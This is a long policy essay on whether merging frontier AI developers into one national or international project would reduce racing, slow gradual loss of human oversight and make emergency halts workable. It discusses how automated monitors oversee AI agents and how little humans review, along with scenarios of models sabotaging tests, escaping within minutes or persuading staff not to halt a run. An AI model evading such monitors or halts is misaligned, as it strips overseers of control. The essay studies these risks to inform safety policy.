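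| Situation (invented numbers) | Rival that sets the limit | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | Nearest American laboratory, 0.1/0.5 | 0.2 |
| After the merger | Foreign rival, 0.3/1 | 0.3 |
| After the merger, rival reaches 0.8 | Foreign rival, 0.2/1 | 0.2 |
| After the merger, rival reaches 0.9 | Foreign rival, 0.1/1 | 0.1 |
| The same, but pooled resources lift the project to 1.1 | Foreign rival, 0.2/1 | 0.2 |
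| After the merger, rival stays at 0.7 and its enmity falls to 0.5 | Foreign rival, 0.3/0.5 | 0.6 |

The merger improves safety only while the foreign rival stays below 0.8. If the rival was already at 0.8 or above, the merger doesn't improve safety even if it provokes nobody, because the American laboratories were not limiting safety. The largest gain, in the last row, comes from reducing the rival's hostility without changing anyone's capability.

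### What the model leaves out

In this model, a team without rivals always chooses total safety, because the only disadvantage of caution is falling behind in the race. A real monopolist could still hurry because it wanted the cures and profits that AI might bring sooner. It might also not know how to make a system safe, even if it went slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides what it calls the racing hurdle into three parts: discounting (valuing early benefits more than late ones), the harm that each developer's risk does to others, and the contest to be first. A merger would end the contest among the merged laboratories and make them share one another's losses. It would not reduce their impatience, and outsiders would still bear most of the harm.

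Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) also found that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of the pool to speed, a result that favors merging.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the probability of a safe system after research time τ as 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which researchers learn about safety. A merger that ended a race would lengthen τ, but it could also lower λ. If one closed project learned a third more slowly than many independent groups do, it would need 50% more time to reach the same level of safety. The proponents of MAGIC, the plan for a worldwide monopoly, concede that independent groups would probably learn faster.

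Competing developers might also avoid racing without a merger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. At intermediate levels of danger there are two equilibria. In one, both firms race. In the other, equally capable firms pause when their capabilities are modestly ahead of safety, but race when capabilities are too far ahead. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favor the slower equilibrium, but even very fast safety progress does not rule out the race. If companies can reach the slower equilibrium on their own, a merger would do much less to reduce racing.

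According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh's study of two firms in this position found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slow pace. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowing more about one's rivals makes the race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because ignorance can help firms that have no agreement, since none of them knows how narrow the gap between them is, but firms trying to keep an agreement need to see whether the others are keeping it.

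### How much American racing a merger would end

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider merging all western AGI development into one project. They expect this would lead to less racing between western developers, "but maybe not a lot less". Teams inside the project might race one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. They also argue that competition sometimes makes developers safer.

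The concern that internal teams would race each other is the weakest of these objections. Teams would certainly compete for chips and credit, and a team leader might skip a test to finish first. But colleagues lose less from each other's success than rival companies do, and a director can order both teams to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. In the worked example, if the nearest American laboratory becomes an internal team that is still 0.1 behind, the foreign rival becomes the tighter constraint once enmity between the two teams falls from 0.5 to one third. Internal competition would have to stay quite bitter to cancel the benefit of merging.

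A stronger objection to merging developers is that they also compete over safety. Hadshar and Davidson note that companies have reasons to examine competitors' systems for faults, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Anthropic's policy is also evidence of this competition. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version in 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such a framework and say that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Version 3.0 of the policy also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost.

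Competition seems to help with safeguards that are cheap or that customers notice, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, because companies copy these from each other. But a long pause is expensive, and customers cannot easily tell whether a system inside the laboratory might sabotage its own testing. A merger would therefore remove some of the pressure to adopt cheap safeguards but make expensive ones more likely, and the expensive ones probably matter more for sudden loss of control.

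Whether a merger is worth those drawbacks depends on how well governments would otherwise regulate the companies. In 2024 Hadshar and Davidson thought it was "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of western racing, though they listed this among the ways they might be wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic complained that government action on AI safety had been slow and that the subject had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. Slow regulation makes a merger look better by comparison, but the same government would also have to run or supervise the project. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a good project and good regulation both depend on that government doing a good job, so a country that lacks one will probably lack the other.

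### Whether a bigger lead would buy time

The strongest argument for a purely American project is that it could increase the American lead over China. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Hadshar and Davidson accept that if pooling all western chips speeds up American development, the United States gets further ahead and can go more slowly later, when its systems become dangerous. In the worked example, a project at 1.1 facing a rival at 0.7 could raise safety to 0.4, twice the level before the merger.

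Several things could prevent this. China might merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. A month spent waiting for a procurement office uses up as much of the lead as a month spent on safety, but the project's safety researchers may have no new system to study during that time. If such delays left the merged project at 0.9 with the rival still at 0.7, its safety would return to 0.2, its level before the merger.

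The project might also gain a longer lead and then refuse to use it for caution. A government that merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop when its engineers asked for time. Suppose, with invented figures, that separate companies have a six-month lead and would use half of it, three months, for caution. A merged project with a nine-month lead would have to use more than a third of it to do better. If it used only a quarter, that would leave a little over two months for caution. Anthropic's promise to wait only while it has a significant lead raises a similar problem. If a government applied the same condition and regarded any lead under six months as too close, it could use only three months of a nine-month lead.

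Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan needs an American government that cares about safety. The Trump administration, they say, has announced that it will pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. They also question how the United States would turn a lead into a safety regime, since it would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American terms or overthrow it without unacceptable losses.

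Someone who favors a national project could answer that the alternative may be worse, because several American companies would still be racing one another, with China close behind and little time for anyone to pause. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that their pessimism could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to respond or if the United States centralizes with surprising efficiency. They still guess that a merger would intensify racing with China and would not significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover. They oppose it mainly because they fear concentrated power, a separate issue. The case for a national lead therefore depends on how much computing power China has, which export controls on chips could change, and on how China would respond to a merger.

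### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticizes the plan for the United States to reach superintelligence first, using assumptions that the plan's supporters usually make. These supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper argues that if both assumptions are true, China has reason to attack American data centers or chip factories before the United States succeeds. China might use cyberattacks or limited strikes in the hope of avoiding a full nuclear war.

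They see three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of such a conflict. China might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, which would be difficult because its data centers are enormous and others can watch its supply chain. Or China might think its own chance of winning is good enough that it need not fight, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. A lead long enough to leave time for safety could therefore also provoke an attack.

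If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. Such an advantage requires AI to improve very rapidly, because other countries would keep up with gradual improvement. With such rapid improvement, the methods that controlled earlier systems may fail before researchers can invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower armies should also expect it to be very dangerous if it escapes, but they do not estimate the probability of loss of control.

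Rendall and colleagues agree that a race could cause a war but are less confident that China would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, and they compare the risk with the one the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. A lead might therefore give the project some quiet months early on, but the danger of attack would be greatest when the project most needed to slow down.

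### Whether both countries would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does best by matching the other's choice. If *q* is the probability that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10*q* for restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, for racing. Restraint is the better choice when *q* is above one ninth, or about 11%, so with these payoffs each country needs only a little confidence that the other will hold back.

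*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. Each side cares more about being ahead of the other than about absolute safety, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and competition pushes safety down to the minimum that still works. Katzke and Futerman's example would also become a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, because each country would then race whatever the other did. The two models therefore differ in how much a government would value being the only one with superintelligence, given that the system might escape its control.

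Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a careful government might still build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, an outcome they regard as equally fatal. They will go ahead, despite knowing the danger. They would stop if they could confirm that China was holding back and their 20% estimate fell below 10%. Merging American developers into a single project does nothing to lower that estimate and may well raise it.

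Losing the race might also be less bad than these examples assume. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest in which a lead raises the frontrunner's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and the loser of a safe contest keeps part of the prize. The paper sets the safety level of a country that races at 0.85. If winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, a country that races can expect at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win. Neither country would have a reason to race if the loser of a safe contest were sure to receive at least 0.85. An agreement to share AI's benefits could therefore reduce the pressure to race without changing the number of developers.

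Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no clear sign in China's public statements or behavior that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of this story. Even the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

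This evidence mostly covers what China does in public, so it could miss a secret program. But if it is right, a well-publicized American project could start the race it was supposed to win, because China would see its main rival combine every leading AI lab to gain an advantage. In the race model, a larger lead discourages the rival from cutting corners. But the players who fell behind in the laboratory game took more risks, and a real government might do the same.

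### Why the project would have to include or bind China

Merging American companies, with or without allied ones, cannot make a Chinese developer stop racing. That requires China to join the project or accept limits that others can verify. If China joined, the foreign rival would leave the race. If it stayed outside but accepted limits, it would stop closing the capability gap with the project, and its enmity might fall if it no longer feared an American monopoly. In the worked example, the merger alone raises safety from 0.2 to 0.3, and halving the foreign rival's enmity then raises it to 0.6.

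Among the plans for a single project, MacAskill's treaty and MAGIC are open to China, while the American and allied plans are meant to keep the project ahead of China. Even the two plans open to China would end the international race only if China agreed to them.

Even a joint project would need ways to check its members, since the United States and China could each suspect the other of keeping a second laboratory at home. Other rivals could also emerge. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programs could afford frontier AI today, but better algorithms will probably eventually allow developers to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement between the two leading countries might therefore only pause the race for some years.

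Binding China to a limit on training would also weaken the case for merging the American companies. China would be unlikely to accept a limit that did not also apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those companies could still race one another below the limit, which a merger would prevent, but neither they nor China could win by building the most dangerous systems first.

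## Whether one project would slow the gradual erosion of oversight

Much of the pressure to hand decisions to AI comes from competition among the organizations that use it, such as banks, hospitals and armies, and merging the AI developers would not end that competition. A bank manager who replaces her loan officers with software is worried about other banks, whether or not OpenAI is ahead of Google. A single project could still help, because the only supplier of frontier AI could decide when to release it, what to charge and what customers may do with it. But its leaders might not want to slow automation, and its own staff could gradually stop overseeing the AI systems that do their research.

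### Why institutions have needed people

Governments, markets and cultures mostly serve human needs, if imperfectly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this has lasted partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but mostly because institutions cannot work without people. In the United States, pay for labor has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Because employers need workers, people have money to spend, so companies make what people want.

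States, too, need people: workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. A government that wants a productive workforce has to build schools, and a police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator must keep his security forces content. Nobody designed most of the protections that come from this dependence, and they are easy to overlook because no society has ever been without them.

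AI would weaken citizens' influence over their governments by doing work that governments now need people to do. If AI systems produced most of an economy's output, most people would no longer live on wages, and governments would rely on taxes on AI profits. Police forces with automated surveillance and weapons would need fewer officers, who might refuse orders. Elections could continue, but citizens would have less labor, tax money and cooperation to withhold from a government that ignored them. Voting might also matter less if politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

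Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem to the state. The government would no longer depend on taxes from its citizens, who would now rely on it for their income. A government AI project meant to protect people from automation would have the same weakness, because it would have to stay answerable to the public while the public was losing influence over the government.

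### Three kinds of competition in one bank

AI developers compete to sell systems that can do more without supervision. Firms that use AI compete to cut costs and delays. States compete for economic and military strength. The example of a hypothetical bank shows how these three kinds of competition work together.

Suppose a bank employs 200 loan officers. One AI developer releases a system that reads an applicant's accounts and recommends a decision, and a few months later another developer offers one that doesn't need an officer to confirm its decisions. The bank hesitates until a competitor adopts the new system and starts approving loans in a minute instead of three days, at a lower interest rate. As customers leave, the first bank lets the AI decide small loans, then large ones, and keeps ten officers to review refusals. Five years later, most of the reviewers have never decided a loan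 themselves, and they agree with the AI almost every time. The banking regulator proposes that a person should decide every large loan, but the finance ministry objects that lending would move to countries without such a rule.

A monopoly on training would remove competition between developers, so new systems might arrive less often, and no developer would have to drop the confirmation step to win a customer. But the competing bank would still have the same reason to adopt whatever system existed, and the finance ministry would still have the same fear. If the project let several companies adapt and sell its models, as in the pre-training plan, those companies might also compete to offer systems that need the least supervision.

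A lot of delegation doesn't need frontier AI. Banks have used statistical credit scores for decades, and models already on the market could take over much of what a loan officer does. A bank could also keep automating with new models too small to need approval under MacAskill's treaty.

| Competition | How it affects the bank | Monopoly on training | Monopoly on training and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
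| Between AI developers | Each new system needs less supervision | Mostly removes it | Removes it for frontier AI |
| Between firms that use AI | A competing bank lends faster and more cheaply | Leaves it | Can limit it for frontier AI |
| Between states | The ministry fears that lending will move abroad | Leaves it | Leaves it, unless the project binds rival states |

### What control over deployment would add

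Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People therefore choose twice, when they invent something and when they adopt it. A project with a monopoly on training would control only the invention. If it also controlled deployment, it could influence adoption through the pace of release, the permitted uses and the price.

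The project could hold back the lending system until bank supervisors had tested it, then release it to every bank on the same day, so that none gained by moving first. It could also write into the license that a person must approve every refusal. Every bank that used the system would then bear the same cost, and none would lose customers by being careful. A banking regulator could impose the same rule without any monopoly, but the project would have an unusually strong way to enforce it, because it could cut off a bank that broke the rule. Neither could easily make the reviewers pay attention, and the ten officers who agree with the AI almost every time would still satisfy the license.

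The effect of price is less obvious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loan decision costs $2 to make with AI, while the cost by hand varies evenly from $10 for the simplest loans to $110 for the hardest. If developers compete, the price falls toward $2 and banks delegate every decision. If a single project has a monopoly and charges *P*, banks delegate only the decisions that cost more than *P* by hand, a share of (110 − *P*)/100. The project earns *P* − 2 on each of these, so its profit is highest at a price of $56. At that price, banks delegate 54% of decisions and the project earns an average of about $29 per application, including the applications banks decide by hand.

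So a monopoly that sought only profit would slow automation. To slow it further and hold delegation to 20%, it would have to charge $90, which would cut its profit by 40%, to $17.60 per application. But a project that knew enough about each loan could price each one separately, at slightly less than the cost of deciding it by hand. It would then earn the most by taking over every decision, and automation would go as far as it does under competition.

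The best reply to the worry about erosion is that a public project would not have to maximize profit. It can decide to leave the loan officers in place, which five competing companies cannot agree to do. But its government would face complaints from companies that wanted cheaper AI and from borrowers paying more for slower loans. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

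They also warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones whose people have lost the most influence. A national project that delayed automation at home would face this problem. An international project could release a system everywhere at once, which would answer the finance ministry's objection, at least for frontier AI. But governments could still compete by giving the same system more authority, for example by letting it choose military targets. Gradual loss of control is therefore a much better argument for an international project with power over deployment than for a national one that only trains models.

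### A government that lives on AI revenue

A project that sold AI to a whole country would earn a great deal of money, and that money could make delay less likely over time. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. A government with oil revenue can pay its army and supporters without taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their revenue from AI to have the same incentive, but stronger. An oil state still needs teachers, engineers and soldiers, while AI could replace those people as well as fund the government.

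The comparison relies on the resource curse, the claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse in the long run, which the economist Paul Krugman calls a "familiar though controversial proposition". Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, and the usual explanation is that it already had strong institutions. This suggests that AI revenue would be most dangerous in countries where governments are already hard to hold to account. Norway's example is less reassuring about a government that has not needed its citizens' work for decades, because Norway's government has always needed that work.

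A government could also fund itself with taxes from five competing AI companies, so the problem does not come from the monopoly alone. But a state-owned project would pay its profits directly to the treasury, and the government would not have to bargain with private owners who could withhold investment or fund an opposition campaign. MacAskill's treaty would share some of the profits among many countries, but that money would still go to governments.

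Slowing automation also conflicts with keeping the public strong enough to object. Forethought's Hadshar and Davidson note that competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better AI sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project would lack that incentive, so they expect the rest of the world to have much less access to advanced AI. Slow release would keep the loan officer employed, but the project's staff might use systems years ahead of anything available to a newspaper, trade union or court that wanted to investigate them.

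Voters have the most influence over a government while it still needs their work and taxes. A decision to delay automation is therefore easiest to obtain early, when AI has replaced few people, and becomes harder to defend as AI revenue grows. Hadshar and Davidson make the related point that any safeguards written into a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project could more easily abandon them.

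Citizens could try to secure their position early. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes criticizing Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that the state give everyone money from AI taxes but require them to invest it and spend only the yearly return. People would then have their own income without depending on new payments every year. Kulveit replied that such property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Both points seem right. The investments would make it harder for a government to cut people off, because it would have to seize their property openly instead of letting a benefit shrink, but they would not make the government depend on its citizens again.

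### Erosion inside the project

Even a project that kept AI out of the banks would probably use it heavily in its own laboratory. Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how quickly such use can grow. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, by the company's own index. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, so the rise may have taken only five months.

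According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on the scale Anthropic used, which was developed by the research nonprofit Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. In August, Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work had reached AL5.

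Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. People can also rate automation, as Epoch AI has done by rating how far current AI automates each of over sixty research tasks, though it describes its list as a first attempt. The 26% figure is best read as evidence of a fast rise rather than as a precise amount.

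Supervision at this scale is mostly automated. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore received about one transcript in every one to two million through this channel. Staff also see the results of the work they assign, which is another form of human oversight, but nobody could have read more than a tiny fraction of what the agents did.

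The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. When work is waiting on reviewers, managers are tempted to require less review. They might first exempt small changes, then changes to systems that have never caused trouble, then anything that an AI reviewer has approved. A project without rivals could more easily let the queue grow, but it would still face pressure to cut review from its budget, its deadline and researchers who wanted their results.

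Outside reviewers can catch some of this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the company's August report that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. A threshold is of limited use if people can honestly disagree about whether a model has passed it, and a project that judged its own models in private might never hear a dissenting opinion.

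A merger might make such reviews more open. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. A worldwide monopoly would have no other developers to worry about, but a national project would still want to hide its methods from foreign rivals and could use state secrecy laws to do so.

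### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's two space shuttle disasters show how an organization can come to tolerate growing departures from its own standards even when it faces little commercial competition. In January 1986, a seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The presidential Rogers Commission reported later that year that hot gas had been damaging such seals since the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The designers had not expected the gas to touch the seals. As the damage recurred, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, raised the amount they considered acceptable.

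In July 1985 NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. On the night before Challenger's last flight, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that year that the shuttle's specifications did not allow debris from the tank to hit it, yet foam had come loose on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which pictures existed. Because shuttles had always returned safely despite losing foam, managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times during the flight to get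 pictures of the damaged area, but managers did not pursue the pictures. The board saw clear similarities to the Challenger accident.

NASA still had competition in 1986, when Europe's Ariane rocket was winning satellite customers, so the loss of Columbia in 2003 is a clearer example of pressure without commercial rivals. By then the shuttle no longer launched commercial satellites, and the pressure on its managers came largely from a February 2004 deadline for a major stage of the International Space Station. The Rogers Commission had also found that the United States' reliance on the shuttle as its main way of reaching space put NASA under "relentless pressure" to fly more often. A country's only AI project could face the same pressure, with every ministry and company waiting for its next model.

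But the Columbia board also held up two Navy programs that had kept their standards as examples to NASA. These were the nuclear reactor program, which had run for decades without a reactor accident, and the submarine safety program. The board recommended a separate technical authority that would control all waivers and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A single AI project could copy this arrangement, but its authority would have a harder job than NASA's, because when reviewers stop understanding the work they approve, there is no sign as obvious as a burnt seal after a flight.

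### Whether people would let it happen

These concerns would matter much less if gradual disempowerment were unlikely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the thesis is convincing only when AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they do not pursue what people want, or when power ends up with a few people. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, so most people might lose influence but humanity as a whole would not. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and would be few enough to make a deal with each other. Its guess is that the disempowerment of everyone, despite well-aligned AI, is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

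Kulveit answers that formal power can stop being real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over them. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organization often serves it more than commands it. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly, and points to Charles I, who fought Parliament and was beheaded. Like Jedlička's objection, this is a reason to expect a fight, but the kings lost their power even though they fought for it.

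The notes also dispute that handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over their lives. At the bank, an applicant whom a prejudiced loan officer would have refused has good reason to prefer the software. This is a serious argument against slowing automation for its own sake, but it depends on people being able to tell whether the AI is well aligned and to take the decision back if it is not. Both would be difficult for a bank that no longer has anyone who can judge a loan.

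The notes include an attempt at the most convincing story in which everyone loses control. It involves about 20 frontier AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. Too many people would have to agree to stop, and companies would give up selling AI that tells unwelcome truths because customers prefer flattery. This suggests that a single project should make the outcome less likely, since a handful of people could halt the process and the project would not have to please customers. But according to the notes, governments would also want AI that justifies what they are already doing. The people most likely to keep their influence would be the handful in charge of the project.

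Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, a republic would be turning into a dictatorship. With several developers, a court or parliament could at least buy its AI from a different supplier than the president's office does.

The notes' last argument is that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, with better knowledge and better AI than anyone has today. That holds only if someone is measuring the change. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A project that supplied every bank would be well placed to count how many loans its systems decided and how often a person overruled them, but also to withhold those numbers.

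## Whether one project could stop in an emergency

Stopping in an emergency takes four steps: someone notices the danger, someone with authority decides to stop, staff carry out the order, and the halt lasts even if others could continue. Supporters of a single project mostly focus on the last step, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, while a worldwide monopoly would stop the whole frontier. The halts that competing developers called in 2026 support this argument, since they were short, partial or both. But that year the US government also shut down a private company's best model in a single evening, without owning the company. Outsiders noticed several of the year's problems, so a monopoly that kept outsiders away might miss similar ones.

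### A pause protocol for a national project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already taken over AGI development and works out how the project could stop. She takes no position on whether the project should exist.

Her protocol begins with technical teams reporting on their models. They would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used for a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Reports would be due well before a model became dangerous enough to stop, to give the leadership some warning. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

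Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could stop a training run at once by going through only one person, a point of contact chosen in rotation from the senior staff. While on duty, this person would not interact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping the run. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it.

Longer halts would need more senior approval. Within about an hour, whoever stopped the run would have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. The board would then decide whether to extend or end the halt. Before a restart, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough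 for a particular use. The board would consist of civilian experts on AI risk, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding.

The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. The project would keep its data centers off outside networks for security, so the White House could not have a remote switch, and the order would go to the same point of contact. Both routes therefore depend on one person being reachable and willing to act, and the project would be wise to have a deputy on duty too.

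Hastings-Woodhouse worries that if anyone on staff could halt the project, a saboteur could hold it up while pretending to be concerned about safety. Junior staff could instead be allowed only to request a halt, which a review team would have to consider quickly. That might be too slow if a model could escape in minutes, a possibility she calls speculative but cannot rule out. Letting everyone halt the project might lose it little time. In an example with invented numbers, if each of 500 staff had a 1% chance per year of raising a false alarm, the project could expect five needless halts a year. If a review ended each within four hours, the project would lose at most 20 hours a year.

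Restarting after a real alarm would be much harder. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a watertight safety case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Under her rules, such a pause could last years.

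The protocol would be hardest to uphold if a halt reached its eighth month and the president asked why chips worth billions of dollars were idle. The board could lawfully refuse to restart. But the suggested model for appointments is two nuclear safety bodies whose members the president nominates, so a determined president might eventually get a more agreeable board.

### Kill switches for nine governments

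MacAskill's plan for an international project would spread the power to stop more widely. In his note for Forethought, the leaders of all nine founding countries have access to kill switches in the project's data centers. He doesn't specify whether one government could use them alone.

If any one of nine governments could halt the project, and each had an independent 5% chance per year of doing so over a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless halt would be 37% in a year (1 − 0.95⁹) and 90% over five years.

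The project could expect an average of 0.45 false alarms a year. If each one halted work for two weeks, the project would lose about six days a year, which is a small loss if the switch could prevent a catastrophe. The political damage is a bigger problem, since after two or three needless halts the other governments might ignore the next alarm or take the switches away.

Requiring several governments to agree to a stop would reduce false alarms but make a real danger easier to miss. The table is based on the assumption that each government has a 50% chance of recognizing a real danger in time.

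| Governments that must act | Chance of a needless halt in a year | Chance of stopping for a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine | 37% | 99.8% |
| Two | 7% | 98% |
| Three | 0.8% | 91% |
| Five | Under 0.01% | 50% |
| Six | Under 0.01% | 25% |

The middle column slightly overstates the risk of a needless halt wherever more than one government must act, because it treats false alarms in the same year as simultaneous. On these numbers, requiring two governments is clearly better than requiring one, because it removes four fifths of the needless halts and hardly weakens the protection. Requiring six, the two thirds of founders that MacAskill wants for major decisions, would make the switches nearly useless in an emergency.

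These figures depend on the nine governments judging independently, which they might not do, since all of them would probably rely on the same project's monitors and engineers. If they always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a needless halt would be 5% and the chance of stopping for a real danger 50%, whichever rule they chose. Having nine switches would help much more if at least some of the governments had their own inspectors inside the data centers.

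The draft treaty also leaves unclear how long a halt would last. Its list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not resuming training, and a simple majority of votes decides anything not on the list. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it might be able to restart a training run the day after an ally stopped it. The founders could use the safety policy, which the treaty requires them to adopt by a two-thirds majority, to close this gap.

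MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a footnote, he offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half and the other eight founders split the rest equally, one ally could destroy about 6% of the project's computing power, and all eight together could destroy half. This would punish a partner that broke the agreement, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous training run, which could continue on the American chips. A false alarm would also do much more damage, because nobody can switch a destroyed chip back on.

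### How competing developers stopped in 2026

The year's fastest halt followed a government order. At 5:21 pm Washington time on June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, three days after Fable went on general sale. Fortune (2026) reports that it did so late the same day, so the halt took less than seven hours.

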